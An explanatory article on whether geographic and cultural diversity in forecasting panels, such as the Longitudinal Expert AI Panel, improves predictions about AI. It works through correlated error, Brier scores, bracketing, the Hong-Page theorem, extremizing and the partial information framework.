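# Does geographic and cultural diversity in forecasting panels improve predictions about AI?

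## What a forecasting panel is and what diversity could change in it

A forecasting panel is a group of people who each forecast the same question, usually so that an organiser can combine their answers into one number. Governments, companies and researchers use panels to forecast elections, wars, inflation and epidemics. They also use panels to forecast when AI systems will reach a given ability, how fast firms and households will adopt AI, and how often it will cause harm. The members are mostly AI researchers, economists, policy analysts and people with a good record in earlier forecasting contests, and most of them live in a few countries. Whether adding members from more countries and cultures would improve a panel's forecasts depends on what the new members know, how they reason, and whether they make the same mistakes as the other members.

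### How a panel works

One of the larger panels on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its first three rounds, which drew 339 experts, 60 proven forecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Participants answer five or six questions about once a month. Each question has a written resolution rule that states which source will settle it, on what date, and what will count. For quantities, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, participants usually give a middle estimate, plus a lower and an upper one to show how unsure they are. The organisers then report the median of the middle estimates. The experts' median for work hours in 2030 was 18%, but a quarter of them said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more.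 When the resolution date arrives, the organisers score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy.

Unlike a one-off survey, a panel questions the same people repeatedly, so organisers can follow how each person's views change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth round, members returned for the first time to a question from the first round, on AI's impact on society by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual weaknesses of expert surveys: framing effects (the wording shifts the answers), selection bias (the people who reply differ from those who don't) and anchoring (a number seen earlier pulls the estimate towards it). Repetition helps with some of these, but a panel can still recruit the wrong people or word a question badly.

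Suppose an organiser asks five people whether Brazil's official business survey for 2028 will find that at least 40% of firms use AI. The resolution rule names the survey, the table and the publication date. The five people give probabilities of 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 70%. Combining these into one number is called aggregation, and the result depends on the method. Here the median is 40% and the mean is 45%. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

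Metaculus compares a question's resolution rule to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the rule differently, at least one of them may get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast is of little use to a reader. LEAP's organisers excluded a question about AI in school teaching hours from their analysis because so many members had misread it.

### The wisdom of crowds

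*Vox Populi* (1907), by the statistician Francis Galton, is the classic demonstration of why people combine forecasts. It analysed a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. After excluding 13 defective cards, Galton had 787 guesses. Their median was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the reported weight of 1,198 pounds.

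Those figures contain copying errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so the other half missed by at least 35 pounds. The errors cancelled because some people guessed too high and others too low. This effect is called the wisdom of crowds, and Metaculus notes that it works only if the group does not all lean the same way. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, which statisticians call correlated error.

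Galton's result comes from a single question, and the crowd might have guessed less accurately about a different ox. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, also objected that Galton had recorded the voice of experts and not of the people. Galton replied that the competitors were too many, and their worst guesses too wild, for most of them to be experts, but he admitted he had no facts to test this. The cards carried only names and addresses, and he suggested that future contests add a line for "Occupation".

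### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Scoring a guess in pounds is easy, since the error is the distance from the truth. A probability needs another method. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions, with forecasts *f* and outcomes *o*, it is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

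Lower scores are better. The panel's median forecast of 40% scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 if the Brazilian survey reports 40% or more, and (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out, which makes 0.25 a useful benchmark. A second scale is also in use, according to the same guide. Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together and runs from 0 to 2, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as large.

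Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One question can never show this, and even a few dozen show it poorly. Nor does good calibration guarantee a good score. Take three forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, of which 40 turn out "yes":

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% on every question | 0.24 |
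| B | 70% on 50 questions, of which 35 come true; 10% on the other 50, of which 5 come true | 0.15 |
| C | Sorts the questions as B does, but says 90% where B says 70% | 0.17 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B scores far better because B can tell likely events from unlikely ones, a skill called discrimination. C is overconfident and still beats A. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that the average Brier score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus the forecaster's miscalibration, minus their discrimination. For C, that is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.09 = 0.17.

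The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters when comparing cultures, because two groups can have the same overall accuracy but differ on each of these measures. *Probability judgment accuracy* compared how people in China, Japan and the United States answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in a warm or a cool climate, and how sure they were of their answers. Overall accuracy was indistinguishable across the three countries, but the Americans and Japanese were better calibrated and the Chinese participants were better at discrimination. Changing a panel's membership could therefore improve its calibration without changing its overall accuracy.

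Scores are also used to identify superforecasters, a name that comes from a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the 2010s. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe such a tournament in *Forecasting Tournaments* as a competition on equal terms that reveals who gives the more accurate probabilities on which topics. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won partly by moving its best performers into elite groups. LEAP counts forecasters as superforecasters if they finished in the top 2% in any year of that tournament or later scored highly on a public forecasting site. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* found that the group kept up its accuracy two years in a row, which is less likely to be luck than one good year. Superforecasters are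 selected only on their forecasting record, so they may have no special knowledge of AI.

### Three kinds of diversity

People use "diversity" to mean several things that don't necessarily occur together. Demographic diversity means that panel members differ in country, culture, language, sex or age. Information diversity means that they know different facts. Cognitive diversity means that they interpret facts and reason from them differently.

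In the Brazilian example, two members from São Paulo and Toronto differ demographically. But if both have read only last year's survey report and both draw a straight line through the past results, they have the same information and reason the same way, so the second adds very little. Two Canadians could differ more if one had seen a software company's sales figures and the other based a forecast on how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies.

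Forecasts about AI provide an example of cognitive difference. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mostly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Experts who agreed on the timing could therefore still forecast very different growth.

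An organiser can also create cognitive diversity regardless of who the members are. In the experiments in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, some people judged by intuition and others by deliberate analysis. Crowds that mixed the two methods did better than crowds that used only one. In one of the studies, mixed crowds did better even though the intuitive judgments were individually worse, because their errors were less correlated with those of the analytical judgments.

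### How country or culture could alter a forecast

The simplest way diversity could improve a panel's forecasts is by adding local knowledge. A member in São Paulo may have heard that Brazil's next business survey will count AI features inside ordinary accounting software, which would raise the reported rate of AI use. Forecasters abroad would have no reason to know this. But it wouldn't help the same member answer a question about South Korean hospitals or the next American language model.

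Ways of reasoning may also differ between cultures. *The cross cultural variation of probability judgment accuracy* studied 607 White American, Mexican-American and Mexican participants and linked differences in calibration to holistic reasoning, a tendency to focus on context and relationships more than on separate objects. The Chinese-language review *过度自信的跨文化差异* ("Cross-cultural differences in overconfidence") points to schooling. According to the review, American schools train pupils to look for counter-arguments, which curbs overconfidence, while Chinese schools put more emphasis on memory and inherited knowledge. This is weak evidence of how any one engineer from Shanghai will answer a question about AI.

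General optimism about technology has a broader effect. Someone who grew up among people who expect machines to improve life may give earlier dates for every milestone, regardless of the evidence for each. Adding such a person to a panel moves all its forecasts earlier, which improves them if the panel's dates were too late and worsens them if the dates were already too early.

Two panel members who believe the same thing can give different probabilities because they use the scale differently. For example, one might say 90% to mean "I expect so", while the other keeps 90% for near-certainty and says 70%. The difference shows up in their calibration, and an organiser with enough scored questions can correct for it.

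Panel members may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "firms that use AI" to mean firms that deliberately bought an AI product, while another may include any firm where an employee uses a chatbot. Translation can add further differences. The resulting forecasts look like useful disagreement in the data, but the members are answering different questions, so an average of their answers has no clear meaning.

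A forecaster's country is an unreliable guide to most of these. Weber and Morris (2009) argue that American and Chinese judgments differ because of ways of interpreting problems that only some problems activate, rather than because of fixed mentalities. A difference that appears on questions about potatoes may therefore be absent on questions about computer chips.

### How studies measure background

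Galton wanted one more line on the card. Researchers today have several candidates for that line, and each records something a little different.

- **Residence** is easy to collect. LEAP records it: 67% of the experts in its first round lived in North America, against 60% of the population it set out to represent. Residence misses migration. A researcher who grew up and studied in Chengdu and moved to California last year counts as North American.
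- **Place of first degree** catches that researcher, since most people take a first degree near where they grew up. It misfiles those who went abroad at eighteen, and it cannot register the twenty years since.
- **Surname** lets a study classify people who never answered a questionnaire, by matching their names to the countries where those names are common. It picks up ancestry, often distant. A third-generation American named Nguyen may have no Vietnamese and no Vietnamese news sources, and marriage changes names in ways that have nothing to do with origin.
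- **Self-report** comes closest to how people see themselves. It depends on the categories on offer and on willingness to answer, and the same person may reply differently to "nationality", "ethnicity" and "culture".

Broad groupings make all four measures less precise. "Asia", for example, puts Tokyo, Dhaka and Riyadh together. None of the measures records what a member has read, whom they talk to, or which facts only they know.

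### Two views of what background is worth

One argument for diverse panels is that people with varied backgrounds make varied errors, so combining their forecasts gets closer to the truth. Jack Soll, who studies judgment at Duke University, makes this argument in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the university's Fuqua School of Business. Averaging works best when some estimates fall above the truth and others below it. For that, Soll says, people must come to the task with different perspectives, information and training. People of diverse backgrounds tend to disagree, and "disagreement is the engine of the wisdom of crowds". In AI forecasting, researchers who trained in the same departments, work in or near the same few companies and read the same English-language sources could all misjudge what a Chinese laboratory can do with fewer chips, or how long an Indian hospital takes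 to buy software. A newcomer from elsewhere could improve the panel's average without being more accurate than they are, if the newcomer's errors ran in another direction.

Those who hold the opposing view agree that members' errors must differ, but doubt that background predicts much about those errors. The psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett, in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, give three conditions for a small mixed crowd to beat a uniform one. Members' social identity must predict their judgments, the effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates must fall on opposite sides of the truth. If Brazilians and Canadians give much the same spread of answers, replacing one with the other changes little. People in a uniform group can also disagree widely. "Not all women think alike, not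 all liberals think alike," Chen says in the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018). *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds* describes organisations that recruit for social diversity in the hope of also getting cognitive diversity, and argues that assuming this link is often unwarranted. AI research may be an especially hard case for the first view, since specialists in Seoul and Toronto read the same papers and benchmark results.

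The two views lead organisers to invite different people. An organiser who holds the first would look for forecasters in places such as Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo. One who holds the second would list what the present members don't know, and might invite a chip-supply analyst or a hospital purchasing manager from the next town. If the question is about AI use in Brazil, both organisers may choose the same person.

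## When averaging different forecasters reduces error

An organiser with one free seat on a panel may have to choose between a statistician in Nairobi and a hospital purchasing manager in the next town. The choice depends on how accurate each candidate is and how closely their errors follow those of the people already on the panel, so the less accurate forecaster is sometimes the better addition.

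### The error of an average

Suppose *n* people forecast a quantity, such as the percentage of Brazilian firms that will use AI in 2028. Each person's error is the forecast minus the result. Part of that error is a bias, *b*, that every member shares, perhaps because they all started from the same inflated survey. The rest is individual error, which varies by person and question. Individual errors average zero over many questions, and the average of their squares is the error variance, *s*². The correlation between two members' individual errors is *r*, which is 1 if those errors are always the same and 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

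The panel's mean forecast misses by *b* plus the mean of the *n* individual errors. Squaring the sum of *n* errors produces *n*² products. In *n* of these, a member's error multiplies itself, which gives *s*² on average. In the other *n*(*n* − 1), it multiplies someone else's error, which gives *rs*² on average. Adding them up and dividing by *n*² leads to:

Expected squared error of the mean = *b*² + *s*² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*]

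As the panel grows, the part in square brackets shrinks towards *r*, and the whole expression towards *b*² + *rs*².

If members typically miss by about ten percentage points (*s*² = 100), their errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, and they have no shared bias, one person's forecast has an expected squared error of 100. Averaging ten people's forecasts reduces this to 55, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 50.5. Adding more people cannot bring it below 50. A shared bias of six points would add 36 to each of these figures.

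The same result can be expressed as a number of independent forecasters. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) discusses a formula by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler for what an additional expert contributes when their views correlate with those of existing experts. In the simple case here, *n* correlated members are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent forecasters, a hundred to 1.98, and a million to slightly less than two.

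### Mixing two regions

Now suppose five of the ten members come from one region and five from another. Everyone is as accurate as before, and errors within a region still correlate at 0.5, but errors in different regions correlate at only 0.2. By the formula, the mean of each group of five has an expected squared error of 100 × [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5] = 60. The product of the two groups' errors averages 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the mean of all ten has an expected squared error of (60 + 60 + 2 × 20)/4 = 40.

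| Panel of ten | Correlation across regions | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All from one region | none needed | 55 |
| Five from each of two regions | 0.45 | 52.5 |
| Five from each of two regions | 0.2 | 40 |
| Five from each of two regions | 0 | 30 |

If the cross-regional error correlation is 0.2, replacing five members with forecasters from another region reduces error more than three times as much as adding ninety more from the same region. At 0.45, the replacement lowers the panel's squared error by only 2.5, and that gain would disappear if the newcomers were slightly worse forecasters, with individual squared errors averaging 110 instead of 100. At 0.2, their average could reach 178 before the gain disappeared. Regional mixing therefore helps only if errors correlate clearly less across regions than within them.

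Regions can also differ in bias. If the first group's forecasts are six points too high on average and the newcomers' are six points too low, the biases cancel and the panel's squared bias falls from 36 to zero. If the newcomers' forecasts are instead ten points too high, the panel's bias rises from six points to eight, and its squared bias rises from 36 to 64. Newcomers can therefore reduce or increase the panel's error depending on their bias, even when the correlations are the same.

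An organiser rarely knows *r*, and it probably differs between questions about local hospitals and questions about the next language model. Estimating it takes many scored questions. If two people have answered 30 questions and their errors correlate at 0.2, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Pooling many pairs of members narrows that range, but by less than you might expect from the number of pairs, because they all answered the same 30 questions.

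### Bracketing and the diversity prediction theorem

The correlation formula describes what to expect over many questions. A related identity holds exactly on every single question. It is the diversity prediction theorem, associated with the social scientist Scott Page:

(Mean forecast − truth)² = average of (forecast − truth)² − average of (forecast − mean forecast)²

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their forecasts. Each member's error is the difference between their forecast and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged across members, the cross terms cancel because the members' differences from the mean add up to zero.

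Here are three pairs of forecasts of a share that turns out to be 40%:

| Forecasts | Members' average squared error | Variance of the forecasts | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 30% and 60% | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 50% and 80% | 850 | 225 | 625 |

In the top two rows, the individual errors are the same size, ten and twenty points, but 50% and 60% are both too high, while 30% and 60% fall on opposite sides of the truth. According to *Forecasting*, a long review of forecasting methods by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), Richard Larrick and Jack Soll introduced the term "bracketing" for the second case. If error is measured as simple distance from the truth, the mean of two forecasts that don't bracket the truth has an error equal to the average of the two individual errors, here 15 points. When the forecasts do bracket the truth, the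 mean's error is smaller than that average, here five points.

How often two forecasters bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low, depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve and have no bias, the forecasters bracket the truth half the time when their errors are uncorrelated, 44% of the time at a correlation of 0.2, and a third of the time at 0.5. A shared bias makes bracketing less common.

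More disagreement can make a panel less accurate, even though the theorem subtracts the variance. The forecasts in the bottom row of the table are exactly as spread out as 30% and 60%, but the squared error of their mean is 25 times as large. Moving a forecast from 60% to 80% added 200 to the variance but 600 to the average squared error. The two terms are not independent, because changing the spread requires changing somebody's forecast, which also changes that person's error. Extra spread helps if it comes from people whose forecasts lie on the other side of the truth, but nobody knows in advance which side that is.

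The theorem also applies only to the mean, but organisers of AI panels often report the median. In the earlier example about Brazilian firms, the five forecasts were 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 70%. Adding a sixth forecast of either 5% or 30% would lower the median from 40% to 37.5%. The mean would fall from 45% to 38.3% if the new forecast were 5%, and to 42.5% if it were 30%. Using the median gives a panel some protection from newcomers' wild forecasts, but it also ignores how strongly a well-informed newcomer disagrees.

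### A test on professional economists

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, tested whether widely spread forecasts are more accurate. They used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists that began in 1968 and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now publishes. An average of 37 economists took part each quarter. For nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars, Reia and Fontanari compared the spread of the forecasts with the error of the mean forecast.

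The mean forecast was less accurate when the economists disagreed more. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. The last correlation was of borderline statistical significance.

This refutes the claim that more spread means more accuracy, but it isn't evidence that diverse panels do worse. Some quarters are harder to forecast, and in those quarters economists disagree more and make larger errors. Reia and Fontanari also simulated unbiased economists whose forecasts had the same spread as the real ones. In the simulation, spread and error correlated even more strongly, at 0.37 to 0.44. To learn whether different members would help, a researcher has to compare two panels that answer the same questions, as the experiments on mixed and uniform crowds do.

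Real economists tended to err in the same direction. Across 8,650 sets of forecasts covering ten economic indicators, their mean forecast beat most of the individuals in 67% of cases, compared with 99.8% for simulated, unbiased economists. In 85% of the real cases, the mean missed by more than chance would explain if the economists had been unbiased.

*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) extended the work to 15,455 sets of forecasts and 20 indicators. The mean forecast missed by 20% on average, and a randomly chosen economist by about 22%. A typical set included 35 economists. If their errors had been unbiased and unrelated, averaging their forecasts would have cut the error to about a sixth of a single economist's. The best economist in each round missed by 15%, but nobody could identify that person until the result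 was known. A standard statistical model that extrapolated from past values missed by 31%.

Some of this shared error comes from unpredictable events rather than the economists' similar backgrounds. When a financial crisis or a pandemic hits unexpectedly, forecasters everywhere miss in the same direction, and no choice of panel members prevents it. Unexpected research breakthroughs cause the same problem for forecasts about AI. Part of *r* therefore comes from such events, and only the rest depends on whom the organiser invites.

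### When a weaker forecaster improves the average

The panels discussed so far have mostly had equally accurate members. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) analysed the general case, in which members may be biased and their errors may be related in any pattern. They defined a crowd as wise if its expected error is smaller than an individual's. A simple average does not always meet this definition when the individual is not drawn at random from the crowd. A known expert, for instance, may have a smaller expected error than the average. But they proved that some set of weights, fixed in advance, always gives the crowd a smaller expected error than the individual, though in the extreme case those weights could heavily favour the expert.

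The algebra of averages also gives an exact condition for when one newcomer helps. Call the panel's present expected squared error *V*, the newcomer's own expected squared error *v*, and the average product of the newcomer's error and the panel's error *c*. Adding the newcomer to a panel of *n* and taking a simple average reduces the expected squared error if:

*v* + 2*n* × *c* < (2*n* + 1) × *V*

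When a newcomer joins a panel of ten, *c* has twenty times the weight of the newcomer's own expected squared error. The earlier panel of ten members from a single region has *V* = 55, and each member has an expected squared error of 100. If a newcomer with an expected squared error of 200 joins, and their errors correlate at 0.2 with each member's, the panel's error falls from 55 to 51.8. An eleventh member like the existing ten would reduce it only to 54.5, so the worse forecaster improves the panel about seven times as much. But at a correlation of 0.45, the newcomer raises the panel's error to 57.6. The break-even correlation is about 0.34.

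A small panel, however, gains more from another member of the usual kind than from the weaker newcomer with a correlation of 0.2. Two members of the usual kind have an expected squared error of 75. Adding a third lowers it to 66.7, while adding the newcomer lowers it only to 68.1. In a panel of three, each person's own mistakes make up a large part of the total error, so accuracy matters more.

*Optimal Forecasting Groups*, by P. J. Lamberson and Scott Page, derives a general rule from this. Its model sorts forecasters into types whose members are equally accurate and whose errors vary together more closely than those of people of different types. The most accurate type should make up most of a small group, but a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors vary together least, even if those members are individually less accurate.

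Suppose, for example, that a panel can include AI researchers, with an error variance of 100, and industry managers, with an error variance of 200. The product of two people's errors averages 50 among researchers, 30 among managers and 20 between a researcher and a manager. The best panel of three has two researchers and one manager, the best panel of ten has four researchers and six managers, and the best panel of a hundred has only about a quarter researchers. Managers make up more of the larger panels because individual mistakes largely cancel there, leaving mostly the error that members of each type share, which is smaller among managers.

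*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* found that, in large groups, a given loss of accuracy can always be offset by the same gain in diversity. Both results concern statistical types. Country is one possible way to sort people into such types, alongside profession, employer and method, but it works only if people from the same country make more similar errors than people from different countries.

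### The Hong-Page theorem is about search

Advocates of diverse panels often cite another result, known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability", from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their computer simulation, 2,000 random numbers are arranged in a circle and each problem solver searches for the largest. A solver can check only the numbers a few fixed distances ahead, say 2, 7 and 11 places, and moves when it finds a larger one. When one member of a team gets stuck, the next takes over from the same spot. Teams of randomly chosen solvers found larger numbers, on average, than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers used similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

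The accompanying theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that for any answer short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it. Given a few more conditions and a large enough pool, a large team picked at random from the pool will almost certainly outperform an equally large team of the best individual solvers.

Averaging forecasts differs from the simulated task, in which everyone can see at once whether a new number is larger than the old one. The simulated team keeps only good suggestions, so a poor solver does no harm. Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens, and every poor forecast in a panel moves the average. The theorem gives no reason to expect that ten random people would forecast AI progress better than ten good forecasters.

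Mathematicians and philosophers have also disputed what the result means for problem solving itself. Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions. The team of "best" solvers consists of copies of a single solver, so it gets stuck wherever that solver does, while the assumptions guarantee that a large random team includes somebody who can continue. Thompson also argued that the random teams in the simulation succeeded because they were random rather than because they were diverse.

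Daniel Singer (2019) replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that the variety of the members' search methods explains their success. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the result depended on how random the numbers were. When neighbouring numbers were similar, so that skill in one part of the circle carried over to another, teams of the best solvers could win. Singer's defence makes the simulation a fair illustration of how varied methods can help a search. But the simulation is a poor analogy for forecasting, because forecasting skill does carry over between questions, as the superforecasters' repeated success suggests.

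### Why averaged probabilities are underconfident

The diversity prediction theorem also holds for probabilities, with the Brier score as the squared error. The five forecasts about Brazilian firms have a mean of 45% and a variance of 0.032, so the mean's Brier score is 0.032 better than the members' average score whether or not the event happens. But the forecasts cannot bracket the outcome. It is either 0 or 1, and every probability lies between the two, so all five people err in the same direction. When they have different evidence, the best combined forecast may lie outside the range of their forecasts.

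*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip, which lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each forecaster should say 1/(1 + ½), or two-thirds. If both watched the same flip, two-thirds is also the best combined forecast. But if they watched separate flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the best combined forecast is 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%. Both forecasters say two-thirds in either case, so an organiser can't tell from their forecasts alone which combined forecast is right.

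Working through every possible pair of separate flips shows what the average does:

| The two flips | How often this occurs | Average forecast | How often the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and heads | 62.5% | 67% | 80% |
| Heads and tails | 25% | 33% | never |
| Tails and tails | 12.5% | 0% | never |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since the coin is two-headed in exactly two-thirds of the cases in which that person says two-thirds, but their average stays too close to 50%. It is too low when both have seen heads and too high when only one has. Averaging still reduces the expected Brier score from 0.167 for one forecaster to 0.139. This is less than half of the possible improvement, since someone who saw both flips would have an expected score of 0.100.

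The coin example illustrates a general result. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs that any weighted average of differing, calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated and underconfident. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the problem grows with the crowd's diversity. Diversity thus creates a problem for averaging probabilities that it doesn't create for averaging simple estimates of a quantity. If an organiser recruits people with new information and then just averages their probabilities, the panel's calibration may get worse even while its Brier score improves.

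*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes another cause of overly moderate averages, unrelated to information. Probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%, so near either end of the scale, random errors can be larger toward the middle than toward the end. If three people with the same evidence ought to say 95%, random errors might lead them to say 99%, 95% and 80%, which have a mean of 91%. The median is still 95%, so it avoids this distortion. The median does not help in the coin example, because both forecasters say two-thirds and the median is therefore also two-thirds.

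### Extremizing

The usual correction is extremizing, which moves the averaged probability away from 50%. One common method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The organiser raises the average odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

Extremized odds = (average odds)^*a*

A forecast of two-thirds means odds of 2. Raising the odds to the power *a* = 2 gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80%, which is exactly right for two forecasters who saw separate flips. If they saw the same flip, the right power is 1, which leaves the forecast at two-thirds. If ten forecasters each saw a separate flip and all ten were heads, the right power would be 10, and the probability would rise to 99.9%. When the starting chance is even, the right power corresponds to the number of separate, equally strong pieces of evidence behind the forecasts.

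Moving a combined forecast away from 50% is only right if the event had an even chance to begin with. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) notes that the forecast should move away from the prior probability, the one people would give before seeing any particular evidence. This matters for forecasts of AI incidents because many of them concern rare events. Suppose a certain kind of serious accident occurs in 5% of years, and two forecasters with separate evidence of trouble each say 15% for next year. Both have tripled the usual figure, and combining their evidence gives about 37%. An organiser who pushed 15% away from 50% would instead lower the forecast, even though both forecasters had evidence that an accident was more likely than usual.

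Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that forecasts of quantities need the same kind of correction. If three people would all have expected 30% of firms to use AI, and each raises that estimate to 40% because of different evidence, the best combined estimate is above 40%. A plain average can't produce that estimate because it can't exceed the highest individual forecast.

The main difficulty is choosing *a*. Researchers can find the value that would have worked best on old questions, but *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on an online forum, warns that this adds an adjustable parameter to the method. A value that suited a set of geopolitical questions might be wrong for questions about AI, and there are few scored AI forecasts from which to estimate a new one. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) raises the possibility that an organiser should sometimes make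 the average less extreme instead. That would make sense for a panel whose members are all overconfident and have read the same reports.

### The partial information framework

Satopää and colleagues developed the partial information framework to explain how much extremizing a panel needs. Older methods treat differences between forecasters as measurement error, which averaging is the natural way to reduce. In the framework, forecasters differ because each uses only part of the available information. Two people may know different facts or attend to different parts of the same facts. For example, one might judge a campaign speech by its content and another by the audience's reaction. The framework therefore covers both information diversity and one form of cognitive diversity.

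The mathematical version starts with a large pool of tiny pieces of evidence, positive if they favor the event and negative if they count against it. The event happens if the pool adds up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and gives the probability that follows from it. A forecaster who sees none of the pool says 50%, and one who sees all of it says 0% or 100%. In the simplest case, two numbers describe a panel. Delta (δ) is the share of the pool that each member sees, and lambda (λ) is the proportion of that share that any two members have in common.

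To combine the forecasts, the organiser converts each probability into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A forecast of 50% becomes 0, and 60% becomes about 0.25. The organiser then averages the z-scores of the *N* members, multiplies the result by the following factor, and converts it back into a probability:

Multiplier = γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)λ)

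The expression for γ (gamma) is the same as the earlier one for how many independent forecasters a panel is worth, with shared information in place of correlated error. Here is the result for ten members who each see a tenth of the pool and whose average forecast is 60%:

| Information that two members share | Worth in independent members (γ) | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 60% |
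| 90% | 1.1 | 61% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 69% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 97% |

Averaging is fine when the members all know the same things, but when their knowledge barely overlaps, ten hesitant opinions can together justify near-certainty. An organiser who misjudges the overlap can therefore make a very large error.

The paper's 2014 version, *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, tested the method on 44 superforecasters and 123 questions from IARPA-sponsored tournaments. A plain average of their probabilities had a Brier score of 0.132. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gave 0.128, and the new method gave 0.123, about 7% lower than the plain average, with better calibration and discrimination. The method estimated the overlap from the forecasts, without using past outcomes. The set of questions was fairly small, and the researchers presented the test as a demonstration rather than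 a full evaluation.

*Partial Information Framework* reports a larger test of the 100 most active forecasters in one year of the Good Judgment Project. A more flexible version of the method estimated separately how much each forecaster knew and how much of that knowledge each pair shared. Compared with averaging the log-odds, it reduced the typical error by about 2% for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before a question was due to resolve, by 17% at 60 to 90 days and by 21% at 30 to 60 days. The researchers suggest that forecasters had little useful private information to combine at the longest range. That is discouraging for AI panels, which often forecast years ahead.

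In the same test, averages and medians stopped improving after about 30 forecasters. The new method was still improving at 65, the largest number the researchers tried, because it could give extra influence to people who knew something the others didn't. An organiser who uses a plain average therefore gains almost nothing from a 31st member, and can benefit from different forecasters only by including them among the first 30.

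The estimates of who knew what looked plausible. On a scale from 0 to 1, superforecasters had an average information score of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people who worked alone. The information held by two superforecasters from the same team overlapped relatively heavily. This would explain why the average forecast of a superforecaster team needs little or no extremizing, since the members already have most of the available information and have shared it with each other.

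Forecasters in different places can have very different information. *Partial Information Framework* gives the example of two forecasters who each know the voting intentions of one of two politically opposed populations. Each has weak evidence about a national vote, and their forecasts will tend to move in opposite directions. Together they know far more than two people who have studied the same half of the country. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* lists "human diversity" as a factor that should increase the need for extremizing, and collaboration and shared resources as factors that should reduce it. But this is an inference from the model, and neither of the two tests compared panels from different countries.

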